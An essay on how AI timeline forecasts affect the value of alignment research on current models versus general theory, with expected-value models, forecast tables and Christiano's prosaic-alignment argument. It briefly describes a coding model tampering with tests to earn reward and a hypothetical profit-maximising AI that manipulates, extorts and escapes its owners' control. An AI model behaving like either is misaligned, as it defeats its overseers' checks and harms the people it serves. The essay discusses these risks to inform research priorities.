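# How AI timelines change the value of alignment research on current models

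## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. A researcher with three years of funding could work on improving how developers train today's language models to behave, or on a mathematical account of what it means for any agent, however it is built, to have a goal. Which project does more good depends partly on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, and nobody knows when that will be.

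Developers train today's language models in two stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a huge body of human writing. The resulting model can imitate many kinds of writer but has no consistent manner of its own. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, a person or an automatic check scores its attempts, and the developer adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This two-stage method is the current *paradigm*, the dominant way of building AI systems.

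Alignment work on current models accepts the general method used to train them and tries to improve the models it produces. Suppose a model learns to program by earning a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. It may learn to tamper with the tests, because tampering earns the same reward as good code. A researcher can tighten the tests, add a second model that looks for tampering, retrain the first model, and count how often the tampering comes back. If the fix works, the developer can use it in the next training run.

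General theory is alignment research meant to hold however people end up building advanced AI. One branch of it, agent foundations, studies goals, reasoning and decision-making in idealised agents. A standard starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Take an agent that can rank any two gambles over outcomes. Suppose its rankings are transitive, involve no infinitely strong preferences (continuity), and do not flip when someone mixes both gambles with the same third gamble (independence). Then there is a function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when

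E_A[*u*] > E_B[*u*],

where E is the average of *u* weighted by the gamble's probabilities. The proof makes no reference to neural networks or training. The function *u* looks like a goal, but the theorem leaves much of the researcher's question open. If one describes outcomes finely enough, almost any behaviour maximises some *u*, including the behaviour of a rock. A researcher in agent foundations might look for the further conditions that separate a system with a goal from a rock.

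### Degrees of dependence on the paradigm

The two projects sit near opposite ends of a scale, and a good deal of alignment research falls somewhere between them.

| What the result depends on | Example | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| One model | A lie detector fitted to the internal activity of a particular model | The developer trains a successor |
| A training pipeline | A scoring rule that stops models from tampering with tests | Developers stop training on scored tasks |
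| Neural networks | A method for finding which patterns of activity stand for which concepts | Advanced AI runs on something other than neural networks |
| Learning systems | An analysis of when good behaviour in training fails to persist afterwards | Programmers write advanced AI by hand |
| Agents in general | The expected-utility theorem above | Advanced AI turns out not to resemble an idealised agent |

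Even the bottom row assumes something about what advanced AI will be like, though much less than the rows above it do. A single project can also belong to several rows. For example, the numbers inside the lie detector are useless on the next model, but the procedure for fitting such detectors may work on any network whose internal activity a researcher can read. The *carry-over* of a result or skill is the share of its value that survives a change of paradigm, and people who disagree about the three-year choice often disagree about how large it is.

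### Timelines as probability distributions

Strictly, an AI timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "transformative" for AI that brings civilisation-scale changes, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. F(*t*) is the probability that such AI exists by year *t*. The median is the year in which F reaches 0.5, and an 80% interval runs from the year F reaches 0.1 to the year it reaches 0.9.

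Ord's own distribution, from 2026, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. For the researcher with three years of funding, this means roughly a one in ten chance that transformative AI arrives before the project ends and another one in ten that it arrives more than a century from now, which the median alone doesn't show.

Distributions of this kind have a long tail of later dates, because arrival cannot come earlier than today and has no fixed latest date. The tail pulls the median well past the most likely year. Ord illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he put only 27% on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Grouped by American presidential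 term, his probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for anything later. On this forecast, someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

The spread in forecasts comes partly from each forecaster's own uncertainty and partly from disagreement among forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both in a large survey of experts and found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation across all questions. A planner who uses only one expert's median therefore ignores both kinds of uncertainty.

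Short timelines mean arrival within about 5 years, medium timelines mean 5 to 15 years, and long timelines mean more than 15. These terms used to refer to later dates. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner on how much sooner "long" timelines have become: before ChatGPT, people who described their timelines as short often meant 10 to 20 years.

### Why the milestone matters

Forecasters who seem to disagree about a date are sometimes dating different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives dates for an *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group places the *superhuman AI researcher* later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone similarly, as roughly the point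 at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, the milestone in Kokotajlo's forecast above, comes later still.

A forecaster can expect one milestone sooner than another forecaster does and a different milestone later. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster reported a shorter timeline than Eli Lifland's to an automated coder but a longer one to TED-AI. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and a "first general AI system", and in its list of questions for July 26, 2026, the two predicted dates were about four years apart.

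The conditions a forecast assumes matter as much as its definitions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, state that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed the companies down, the actual date would be later, but that would not prove the forecast wrong.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other meanings of "timelines", including the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the time until AI systems are visibly in charge. The earlier of these is the more relevant deadline for alignment research, because a result has to reach developers while they can still act on it. Ord similarly chose his threshold because many plans need to succeed before that point, and any that come to fruition later are likely to be heavily disrupted. He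 accepts that the threshold is vague and that his examples could come true years apart, but argues that such concepts are useful while the boundary is far off and become less useful as it approaches.

The most prominent survey forecast concerns "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a fairly exact definition for its panel. According to Lee's (2026) summary in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the system must outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

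### Forecasts as of November 2026

| Forecaster | Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
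| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AGI as defined above | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

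In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the AI Futures authors, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Three months later, everyone who wrote the November update thought one was likely to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their biggest reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

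Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical one. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When they kept only the model runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

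So the forecast is sensitive to a number that outsiders cannot check well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The evidence justifies somewhat shorter timelines but is rather weak support for a particular year. Mowshowitz holds a similar view. He agrees that timelines should shorten and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

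Most of the gap between these forecasts and the expert panel's 2050 looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Definitions don't explain it, because TED-AI requires more capability than the panel's milestone. An AI must match the top experts at virtually everything to qualify, yet the AI Futures forecasts give TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving within about a year. Some of the gap may come from timing, since the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report.

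Recent track records favour forecasters who expect faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, 18 months of progress is a limited test of anyone's ability to predict when AI will transform the world, and the same forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened between 2023 and the publication of *AI 2027* in 2025, then shortened again in 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every group had brought its estimates forward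 in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

The common argument is that work on current models is worth more if transformative AI comes soon, because developers will then build it with roughly today's methods and theory will have had no time to mature. By the same argument, general theory is worth more if transformative AI comes late, because other methods may have replaced today's by then, while results about agents in general would still apply.

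## How to calculate a project's value when the arrival date is uncertain

The common argument compares the two kinds of research within one scenario at a time. The researcher with three years of funding has to choose before anyone knows which scenario is the real one, and so needs a figure for each project that averages over all of them. A simple version is

V = Σ p(s) × f(s) × a(s) × m(s).

The sum runs over scenarios for when transformative AI arrives, such as short, medium and long timelines. For each scenario *s*:

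- *p* is the probability of the scenario.
- *f* is the chance that the researcher finishes the work, and developers adopt it, before transformative AI arrives.
- *a* is the share of the result that still applies to the AI systems people are building by then.
- *m* is the good that one more unit of useful work does.

Multiplying *f*, *a* and *m* gives the project's *leverage* in a scenario, which is the good that a unit of effort does if that scenario occurs. Two people with the same timelines can rank the projects differently if they disagree about leverage.

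The risk of finishing too late often reduces a project's expected value less than one might expect. Ord considers a book that would take about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so this risk removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, and Ord guesses that an option that takes 5 to 10 years to have its effect would still be the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. He adds that neglectedness, which affects the calculation through *m*, can matter more than lateness.

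### How timing affects each term

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) describes five ways in which the date of a piece of work changes its value. One is *nearsightedness*, which means that the further away an event is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, which lowers *a*. Or they may learn that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, which lowers *m*.

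Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, because AI experts in a then-recent survey had given even odds of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. His own median for transformative AI is now 12 years away, so the discount on early work should be smaller over much of his distribution of arrival dates. The discount should also be smaller for general theory than for work on current models, but not zero, since a theorist can still choose a question that turns out not to matter.

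*Serial depth*, meaning how much of the work must be done in sequence, affects *f*. If a theory needs eight successive insights and each takes a year, hiring more people will not produce it in five years. Ord was less sure of this consideration than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how much longer deep research might need.

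Course setting, self-improvement and growth all make early work more valuable, because they improve or add to later work. Course setting moves other people's effort in a better direction. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do, such as those from earning a degree. Growth means using effort now to get more effort later, by investing money or recruiting colleagues. Ord thought that an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, and that effort spent on growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much as it otherwise would be.

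He concluded that people should concentrate on these activities for the next decade and leave most research on specific risks until afterwards. That decade is now over, so by his schedule it is time for research on specific risks. Even in 2014 he made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, or give the subject enough academic standing to attract others. A research project can therefore be valuable both for its result and for the further work it attracts, and counting only one can give a very different answer from counting only the other.

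### Why extra work adds more when total effort is small

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for putting more work into scenarios where AI arrives early than their probability alone would justify. In those scenarios, fewer people will have had time to work on safety. Work on a problem usually has diminishing returns, so an extra year of research does more good when less has already been done.

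To put a number on this, we need to know how fast returns diminish. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives a rate by assuming we know very little about how hard a problem is. Suppose someone will solve the problem once total effort reaches *D* researcher-years, and not before, but nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *D*. One way to represent this uncertainty is to spread probability evenly over the logarithm of *D*, from a lowest plausible value *x* to a highest plausible value *y*. A difficulty between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years is then as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000.

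If total effort reaches *R* by the time people need the answer, the chance that they have it is

P(R) = ln(R/x) / ln(y/x).

The chance that one extra unit of effort makes the difference is the derivative of this:

P′(R) = 1 / (R × ln(y/x)).

For a given problem ln(y/x) is a constant, so the marginal value of work is proportional to 1/*R*.

Take a problem whose difficulty lies between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. If total effort, *R*, is 1,000 researcher-years, the chance of success is one in three, and an extra researcher-year raises that chance by about 1 in 6,900. If *R* is 10,000, the chance of success is two in three, but an extra researcher-year raises it by only about 1 in 69,000. *R* includes all work done before the deadline, both past and future. A year of research today on a problem that will eventually receive 10,000 researcher-years therefore adds only as much to the chance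 of success as the last of those years.

The constant usually matters less than *R*. A problem whose difficulty might span six orders of magnitude has half the marginal chance of success of one whose difficulty might span only three, but total effort can easily differ between scenarios by a factor of ten.

The 1/*R* rule holds only between *x* and *y*. If a theory needs at least 500 researcher-years and the world will put in only 200 before AI arrives, an extra researcher-year adds nothing, however neglected the subject is. Delaney gives a related reason to favour longer timelines in *What timelines to act on*. People who think catastrophe is very likely should expect most of the scenarios that humanity survives to be long ones, and may do more good by investing in those. But those who think it unlikely should expect the danger to be concentrated in unusually short timelines, which is a reason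 to favour short timelines instead.

The rule also fits some kinds of research better than others. The Global Priorities Project excludes tasks that consist of many repetitions of a known step, because people can estimate fairly well how much work they will take. Some work on current models is like this, such as applying a known fix to each new model. The rule is much better suited to problems like developing a mathematical account of what it means to have a goal. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole research fields, where he also expected benefits to rise roughly with the logarithm of resources.

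### Cotton-Barratt's two estimates

Cotton-Barratt used the rule to compare safety work aimed at two scenarios. In one, roughly human-level AI arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015. In the other it arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. His direct-value model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do:

v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

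Here *v* is the value of a little extra work, *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is the relevance of work done now after allowing for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total relevant effort by the arrival date. The last ratio is inverted because marginal value is proportional to 1/*r*.

His growth model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work leads to more work. Suppose people have done *h* units of work on a problem so far, and the total will grow by a factor *G* before they need the answer. An extra unit now turns a final total of *hG* into (*h* + 1)*G*, which is an increase of 1/*h* in proportion, whatever *G* is. With logarithmic returns, equal proportional increases are equally valuable. The arrival date therefore drops out of the calculation, and past effort replaces total effort:

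v(soon)/v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon).

For the inputs he asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked.

| Ratio | Median | All estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |
| Total effort by arrival, later to soon | 10 | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 |
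| Past work, later to soon | 3 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 |

The direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for the soon scenario is about three times as valuable as extra work for the later one, even though the median respondent thought the soon scenario was less than a quarter as likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so if only growth effects count, work for the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

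Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work was orders of magnitude better than the other, and that the models weakly supported more work on early arrival. The estimates used in the models don't justify a much stronger conclusion. Only the probability estimates were made after a discussion, and the respondents disagreed widely. In the direct-value model, multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Any one respondent may not have given all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but as Cotton-Barratt pointed out, replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

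His "soon" period ran until 2035, so it covers all of what now counts as short timelines and part of what counts as medium. A ratio of 3.3 in favour of "soon" is therefore little help in deciding whether to prepare for arrival in 3 years or in 12.

Cotton-Barratt's two kinds of work only partly match the researcher's choice. He suggested that early arrival favours making assumptions about the kind of AI people will build, so that at least some cases have a solution, while later arrival leaves room for something more comprehensive. When a reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, his forum post announcing the models, asked for examples of work for the soon scenario, he proposed studying the most plausible designs for advanced AI, ways of containing it, and data sets of human values. He accepted that all of these could prove useless in hindsight. However, his models count each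 piece of work in only one scenario. A safety technique for today's AI models may still have some use in 12 years, and a theory may be ready sooner than its author expects, so a comparison of the two has to add up the value of each across every scenario.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers for two projects. The first is on current models and is quick to finish, but its result becomes less useful over time. The second is a theory project that takes far longer but keeps most of its relevance.

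| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current models: finished in time | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Current models: share that still applies | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Current models: product** | **0.81** | **0.50** | **0.20** |
| Theory: finished in time | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Theory: share that still applies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Theory: product** | **0.04** | **0.32** | **0.72** |
| Total effort by arrival | 1 | 3 | 10 |

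Suppose the probabilities of short, medium and long timelines are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If one ignores total effort and treats *m* as the same everywhere, the project on current models is worth

0.3 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.50,

and the theory project is worth 0.36 by the same sum. Dividing each scenario's contribution by total effort gives

0.3 × 0.81/1 + 0.4 × 0.50/3 + 0.3 × 0.20/10 = 0.32

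for current models and 0.08 for theory. The gap grows because theory earns most of its value in scenarios where many other people will also have had time to contribute.

With much longer timelines, the researcher might assign probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. This is close to the view of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median member put a 25% chance on it arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

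| Probabilities (short, medium, long) | Divided by total effort | Current models | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | No | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | No | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | Yes | 0.096 | 0.079 |

If the calculation omits the effort term, the usual argument holds, and as timelines lengthen, theory moves from behind work on current models to well ahead of it. When the term is included, work on current models stays slightly ahead even if the chance of short timelines is only 5%. Longer timelines alone don't necessarily reverse the ranking, because an extra researcher may matter little even in a likely scenario.

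Per unit of effort, each percentage point of probability on short timelines favours work on current models about 15 times as strongly as a point on long timelines favours theory. If the probability of medium timelines stays at 25%, theory has the higher expected value per unit of effort only when the probability of short timelines is below about 3%.

The example also assumes that success is worth the same in both projects. The projects would be equally valuable if a theoretical success were worth about 4.1 times as much as a success on current models under the first set of probabilities, or about 1.2 times as much under the longer timelines. Someone who expects a general theory to solve much more of the alignment problem than any fix for current models could easily accept a ratio of 1.2, but would need a more definite view of what theory can deliver to accept 4.1.

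### Are the effort figures reasonable?

The figures of 1, 3 and 10 for total effort are guesses, but they are in line with estimates based on the size of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and fitted a growth rate of 21% a year. If the field has always grown at that rate and continues to, the total work done by arrival dates 3, 10 and 25 years away is in the ratio 1 to 4 to 66. Growth at that rate for 25 years seems unlikely, and if staff numbers level off after ten years, the ratio is about 1 to 4 to 14.

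*Timelines to what?*, an essay on how timelines should affect career choices, reaches similar weights by a different method. It multiplies impact by 3 in scenarios before 2029, by 1 from 2029 to 2036 and by 1/3 after that, which gives relative weights of 9, 3 and 1. The multipliers come from an internal survey by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving on a slightly different question, and the essay warns that they may be completely wrong.

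The essay applies the multipliers to AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of those decisions may come after transformative AI arrives.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
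| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The period after 2036 goes from the most important of the four to the least. These multipliers reflect both neglectedness and people's ability to target their work better when AI arrives soon. The formula already accounts for targeting in *a*, so using the full multipliers in *m* would count it twice.

### How easily the ranking changes

Research on current models leads only slightly under the longer timelines, and reasonable changes to *m* remove that lead. Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of his models depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, and the same is true of this example. Suppose marginal value falls in proportion to 1/*R*^*k* instead of 1/*R*. Under the longer timelines, the projects are equally valuable at *k* = 0.8, and theory is more valuable at any lower *k*. Under the first set of probabilities, current models still lead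 comfortably at *k* = 0.5.

Uncertainty about future effort also raises the value of theory. Cotton-Barratt noted that the calculation should use the average of 1/*r*, which is larger than 1 divided by the average of *r*. Suppose total effort *r* in the long scenario is equally likely to be 2, because funding collapses, or 18, because governments take up the problem. The average of *r* is still 10, but the average of 1/*r* is 0.28 instead of 0.10. Under the longer timelines, theory is then worth 0.17 and work on current models 0.12. A researcher who thinks interest in AI safety might fall therefore has a reason to do work that will stay useful.

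The choice of whose effort to count matters more. The example divides both projects by the same total, as if they addressed the same problem. If they address separate problems, each should have its own total, and theory's is tiny. Only eight of the roughly 600 active staff in the field-growth count are listed under agent foundations. The count is rough, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and the author's intuition, and one commenter inferred from earlier revisions that the true total might be 50–100% higher. General theory is also broader than agent foundations. But even if theory received a quarter as much effort as work on current models in every scenario, its value would quadruple. The projects would then be nearly equal in value under the first set of probabilities, and theory would be more than three times as valuable under the longer timelines.

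*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives a reason to hesitate before taking that step. If other funders share one's values and know the field, they will already have moved money to wherever it does most good, so a neglected subject is probably neglected because it is unpromising. This objection is weak against comparing short timelines with long ones, since total effort is smaller in short timelines because there is less time. It is much stronger against treating a lack of theorists as a reason to become one. According to the count, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once the largest agent-foundations group listed, ended its technical work in 2024 and took up advocacy. Experts may leave a subject because they think it won't work or because they think there is too little time for it to work. The formula already accounts for a lack of time in *f*, so only the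 first would be a new reason to value theory less.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt that returns always diminish. Competition pushes firms to expand until their returns stop rising, but charities and research fields face no equally reliable pressure. A field of eight people could be small enough that a ninth would add more than the eighth did, for instance by making it possible to check each other's proofs. In that case, 1/*R* would be the wrong rule for theory.

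The value of success can also depend on the arrival date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is likely to go well. Its two authors each estimated the value of a future without takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Their estimates were 30–50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. The estimates for 2035 were also 55–90% higher than for 2045, mainly because the authors expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. They describe these as rough guesses that they might have made differently on another day.

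Adding such values to the example changes the result only slightly. If success is worth 1.4 times as much in medium timelines as in short ones, and 0.8 times as much in long ones, research on current models leads by a factor of 3.8 under the first set of probabilities and 1.4 under the longer timelines.

The formula also leaves out the researcher's option to change direction after three years. Delaney argues that switching from plans for short timelines to plans for long ones is easier than the reverse, because someone who learns that AI will arrive late has time to adjust. This favours starting with current models, except where the later work involves so many steps that must be done in order that nobody can make up the lost years.

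The remaining assumption is how much of the work on current models will still apply later. A commenter on Ord's essay on broad timelines expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to shorter ones. In the example, this assumption matters most in the medium scenario. Under the longer timelines, work on current models would still be worth more than theory even if its results were worth nothing after 15 years, because so many other people would have contributed by then. But if the results kept less than about 30% of their value when AI arrived in 5 to 15 years, theory would be worth more. The researcher therefore needs to estimate how long today's training methods will last, and particularly whether they will still dominate in about a decade.

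## The case for working on current models first

One can argue for work on current models without predicting that today's training methods will last. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano did so in November 2016, before large language models existed. He considered what would happen if people built AGI with methods they already knew, which he called *prosaic* AGI. It would replicate human behaviour without requiring any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

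### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

In 2016, people knew much more about how they might build a superhuman AI system than about how to align it. A programmer could write a reinforcement-learning program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and adjustment, but nobody could write one that would reliably do what people want. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that someone can calculate, such as a score or profit, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a reward.

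Christiano illustrated the danger with an organisation that runs on software and uses reinforcement learning to maximise its profit. The shareholders benefit as long as they control the computers and the reward, and existing laws can restrain the organisation. A much more capable version might sell cheaper products, but it might also influence government policy and extort or manipulate people, until neither its owners nor the police could stop it. Developers could agree to keep such systems weak, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might quickly overtake everyone else.

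Christiano thought that waiting to see what advanced AI looks like, as some people suggested, would not help much if AGI was prosaic, meaning that developers could build it without new ideas about intelligence. Building it that way probably wouldn't give alignment researchers the ideas they lack. They would learn which design works and could experiment on the finished system, which might make them several times more efficient. But he did not expect this to be enough for researchers who had no idea how to proceed. It would therefore be alarming if researchers could not make progress today, because they would probably still be stuck when AGI arrived.

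Christiano also considered that alignment might be very easy, in which case researchers should soon find a candidate solution and can move on. Others, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano doubted that anyone could be confident of this, since they would have to rule out every possible method. Strong evidence that it is infeasible would still be valuable, because people would then know that they could not catch up on alignment after building AGI and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe.

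Models built since then weaken one step of this argument. Christiano expected superhuman systems to come mainly from reinforcement learning. Developers instead start by pretraining models on human text. Forethought points out that this gives the models a deep understanding of human values, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. Researchers who waited for these models therefore gained more than Christiano's argument suggests, but not a general solution. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but does not think this settles the matter.

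### Why a less likely scenario can deserve priority

Christiano gave several reasons to focus on prosaic AGI even if something else was more likely. He expected much of the work to carry over, because other kinds of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques. He also thought having a concrete system to study was one of the best ways to make progress, even for researchers who were sure at least one major idea was still missing.

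Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work mattered perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, because the work has diminishing returns. He also thought an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic, since people would have had less time to invent anything else.

Some illustrative numbers show how these two points combine. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and is prosaic in 40% of those early cases but only 5% of the later ones. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then

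0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12.

If work on an early case counts ten times as much, the share of total importance that belongs to prosaic AGI is

(10 × 0.08 + 0.04) / (10 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.30.

A scenario with a 12% probability thus accounts for 30% of the importance. The other 70% comes from systems that use ideas nobody has had yet, so researchers can prepare for them only with general theory or whatever carries over from known methods.

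Another objection is that even prosaic AGI could take many forms, and a researcher in 2016 could not know which form it would take. Christiano replied that existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on such details. He argued that even in the worst case, where every possible design needs a completely different alignment method, knowing the design in advance would make a researcher at most 1/*p* times as effective, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

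If three designs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the right one, a researcher who has to guess works on the most likely one and is right half the time. Knowing the right design in advance would make the work useful every time, which would only double its expected value.

In the comments, a reader asked whether the limit should use the *least* likely design. The reader imagined a field that divides its effort in proportion to the probabilities. If the design with a probability of 0.2 turned out to be the real one, only a fifth of the field's effort would have gone to it, and knowing the design in advance would have multiplied the useful effort by five. Christiano replied that he meant the first unit of effort, which a person would spend on the most likely design. He agreed that an unlucky person might achieve far less than someone who had known what to work on. The reader accepted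 this but added that a group would still work on several designs to reduce its risk.

Christiano's factor of two is an average over all possible outcomes, while the reader's factor of five describes one unlucky outcome. On average, the divided field puts 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 of its effort into the right design, so advance knowledge would make it about 2.6 times as effective. Dividing the effort makes the average slightly worse but ensures that the field never completely neglects the right design, which is worthwhile when returns are logarithmic.

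The limit is reassuring only when one possibility is fairly likely. Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices of architecture, for which there are relatively few candidates. Someone preparing for whatever might replace neural networks in the 2040s faces many more. If the most likely of them has a probability of 5%, ignorance could make the research 20 times less valuable.

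### The argument in its present form

In a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt agrees that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. But he thinks that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on short timelines because their work would have more leverage there.

Greenblatt gives perhaps a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Ord's essay appeared in March 2026, so these periods end in about September 2028 and March 2031. Greenblatt deliberately states probabilities close to his own view, so that people who defer to one another don't count the same opinion several times. If he took full account of other people's views, his median would be somewhat later, but he doesn't think this would change much.

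Ord puts only a 20% chance on transformative AI within five years, although he is forecasting a later milestone than Greenblatt. The earlier worked example assumed that total effort by the arrival date is 1, 3 and 10 in short, medium and long timelines. Dividing each scenario's probability by its total effort gives short timelines at least three quarters of the total weight on Greenblatt's figures, and still slightly more than half on Ord's. Someone with Ord's timelines could therefore accept much of Greenblatt's conclusion on grounds of neglectedness alone.

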